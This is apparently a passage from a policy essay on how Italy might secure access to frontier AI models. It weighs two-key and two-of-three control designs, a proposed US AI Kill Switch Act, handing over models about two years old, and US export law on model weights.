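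A developer would probably not accept the two-of-three design or one that gives the host its own copy of the newest model, because under either the host could keep the model running after the developer wanted it stopped. The developer's government might also forbid both designs. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed an AI Kill Switch Act (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). It would require the top AI companies to be able to shut down their powerful models when the government ordered it. A company could hardly comply under the two-of-three design, since Italy and a neutral body could outvote it.

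The most promising compromise is to treat new and old models differently. The hospitals in Milan could use the newest model under two keys, while Italy kept its own copy of a model about two years old as the guaranteed substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months. After two years a competitor could match the old model with an eighth of the original computing, so the model would have lost most of its commercial value by the time the developer handed it over. Its dangers would fade more slowly, because a model that could find serious software flaws in 2026 will still be able to find them in 2028. The developer might have to exclude models with that ability from the arrangement.

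Washington could still block the transfer. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than it fits remote use of a model, because the weights are the technology itself, while the law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network. Washington therefore has the clearest legal power to stop the copy that would best protect Italy from a cut-off, so Italy would need to have that copy in Milan before any quarrel began.
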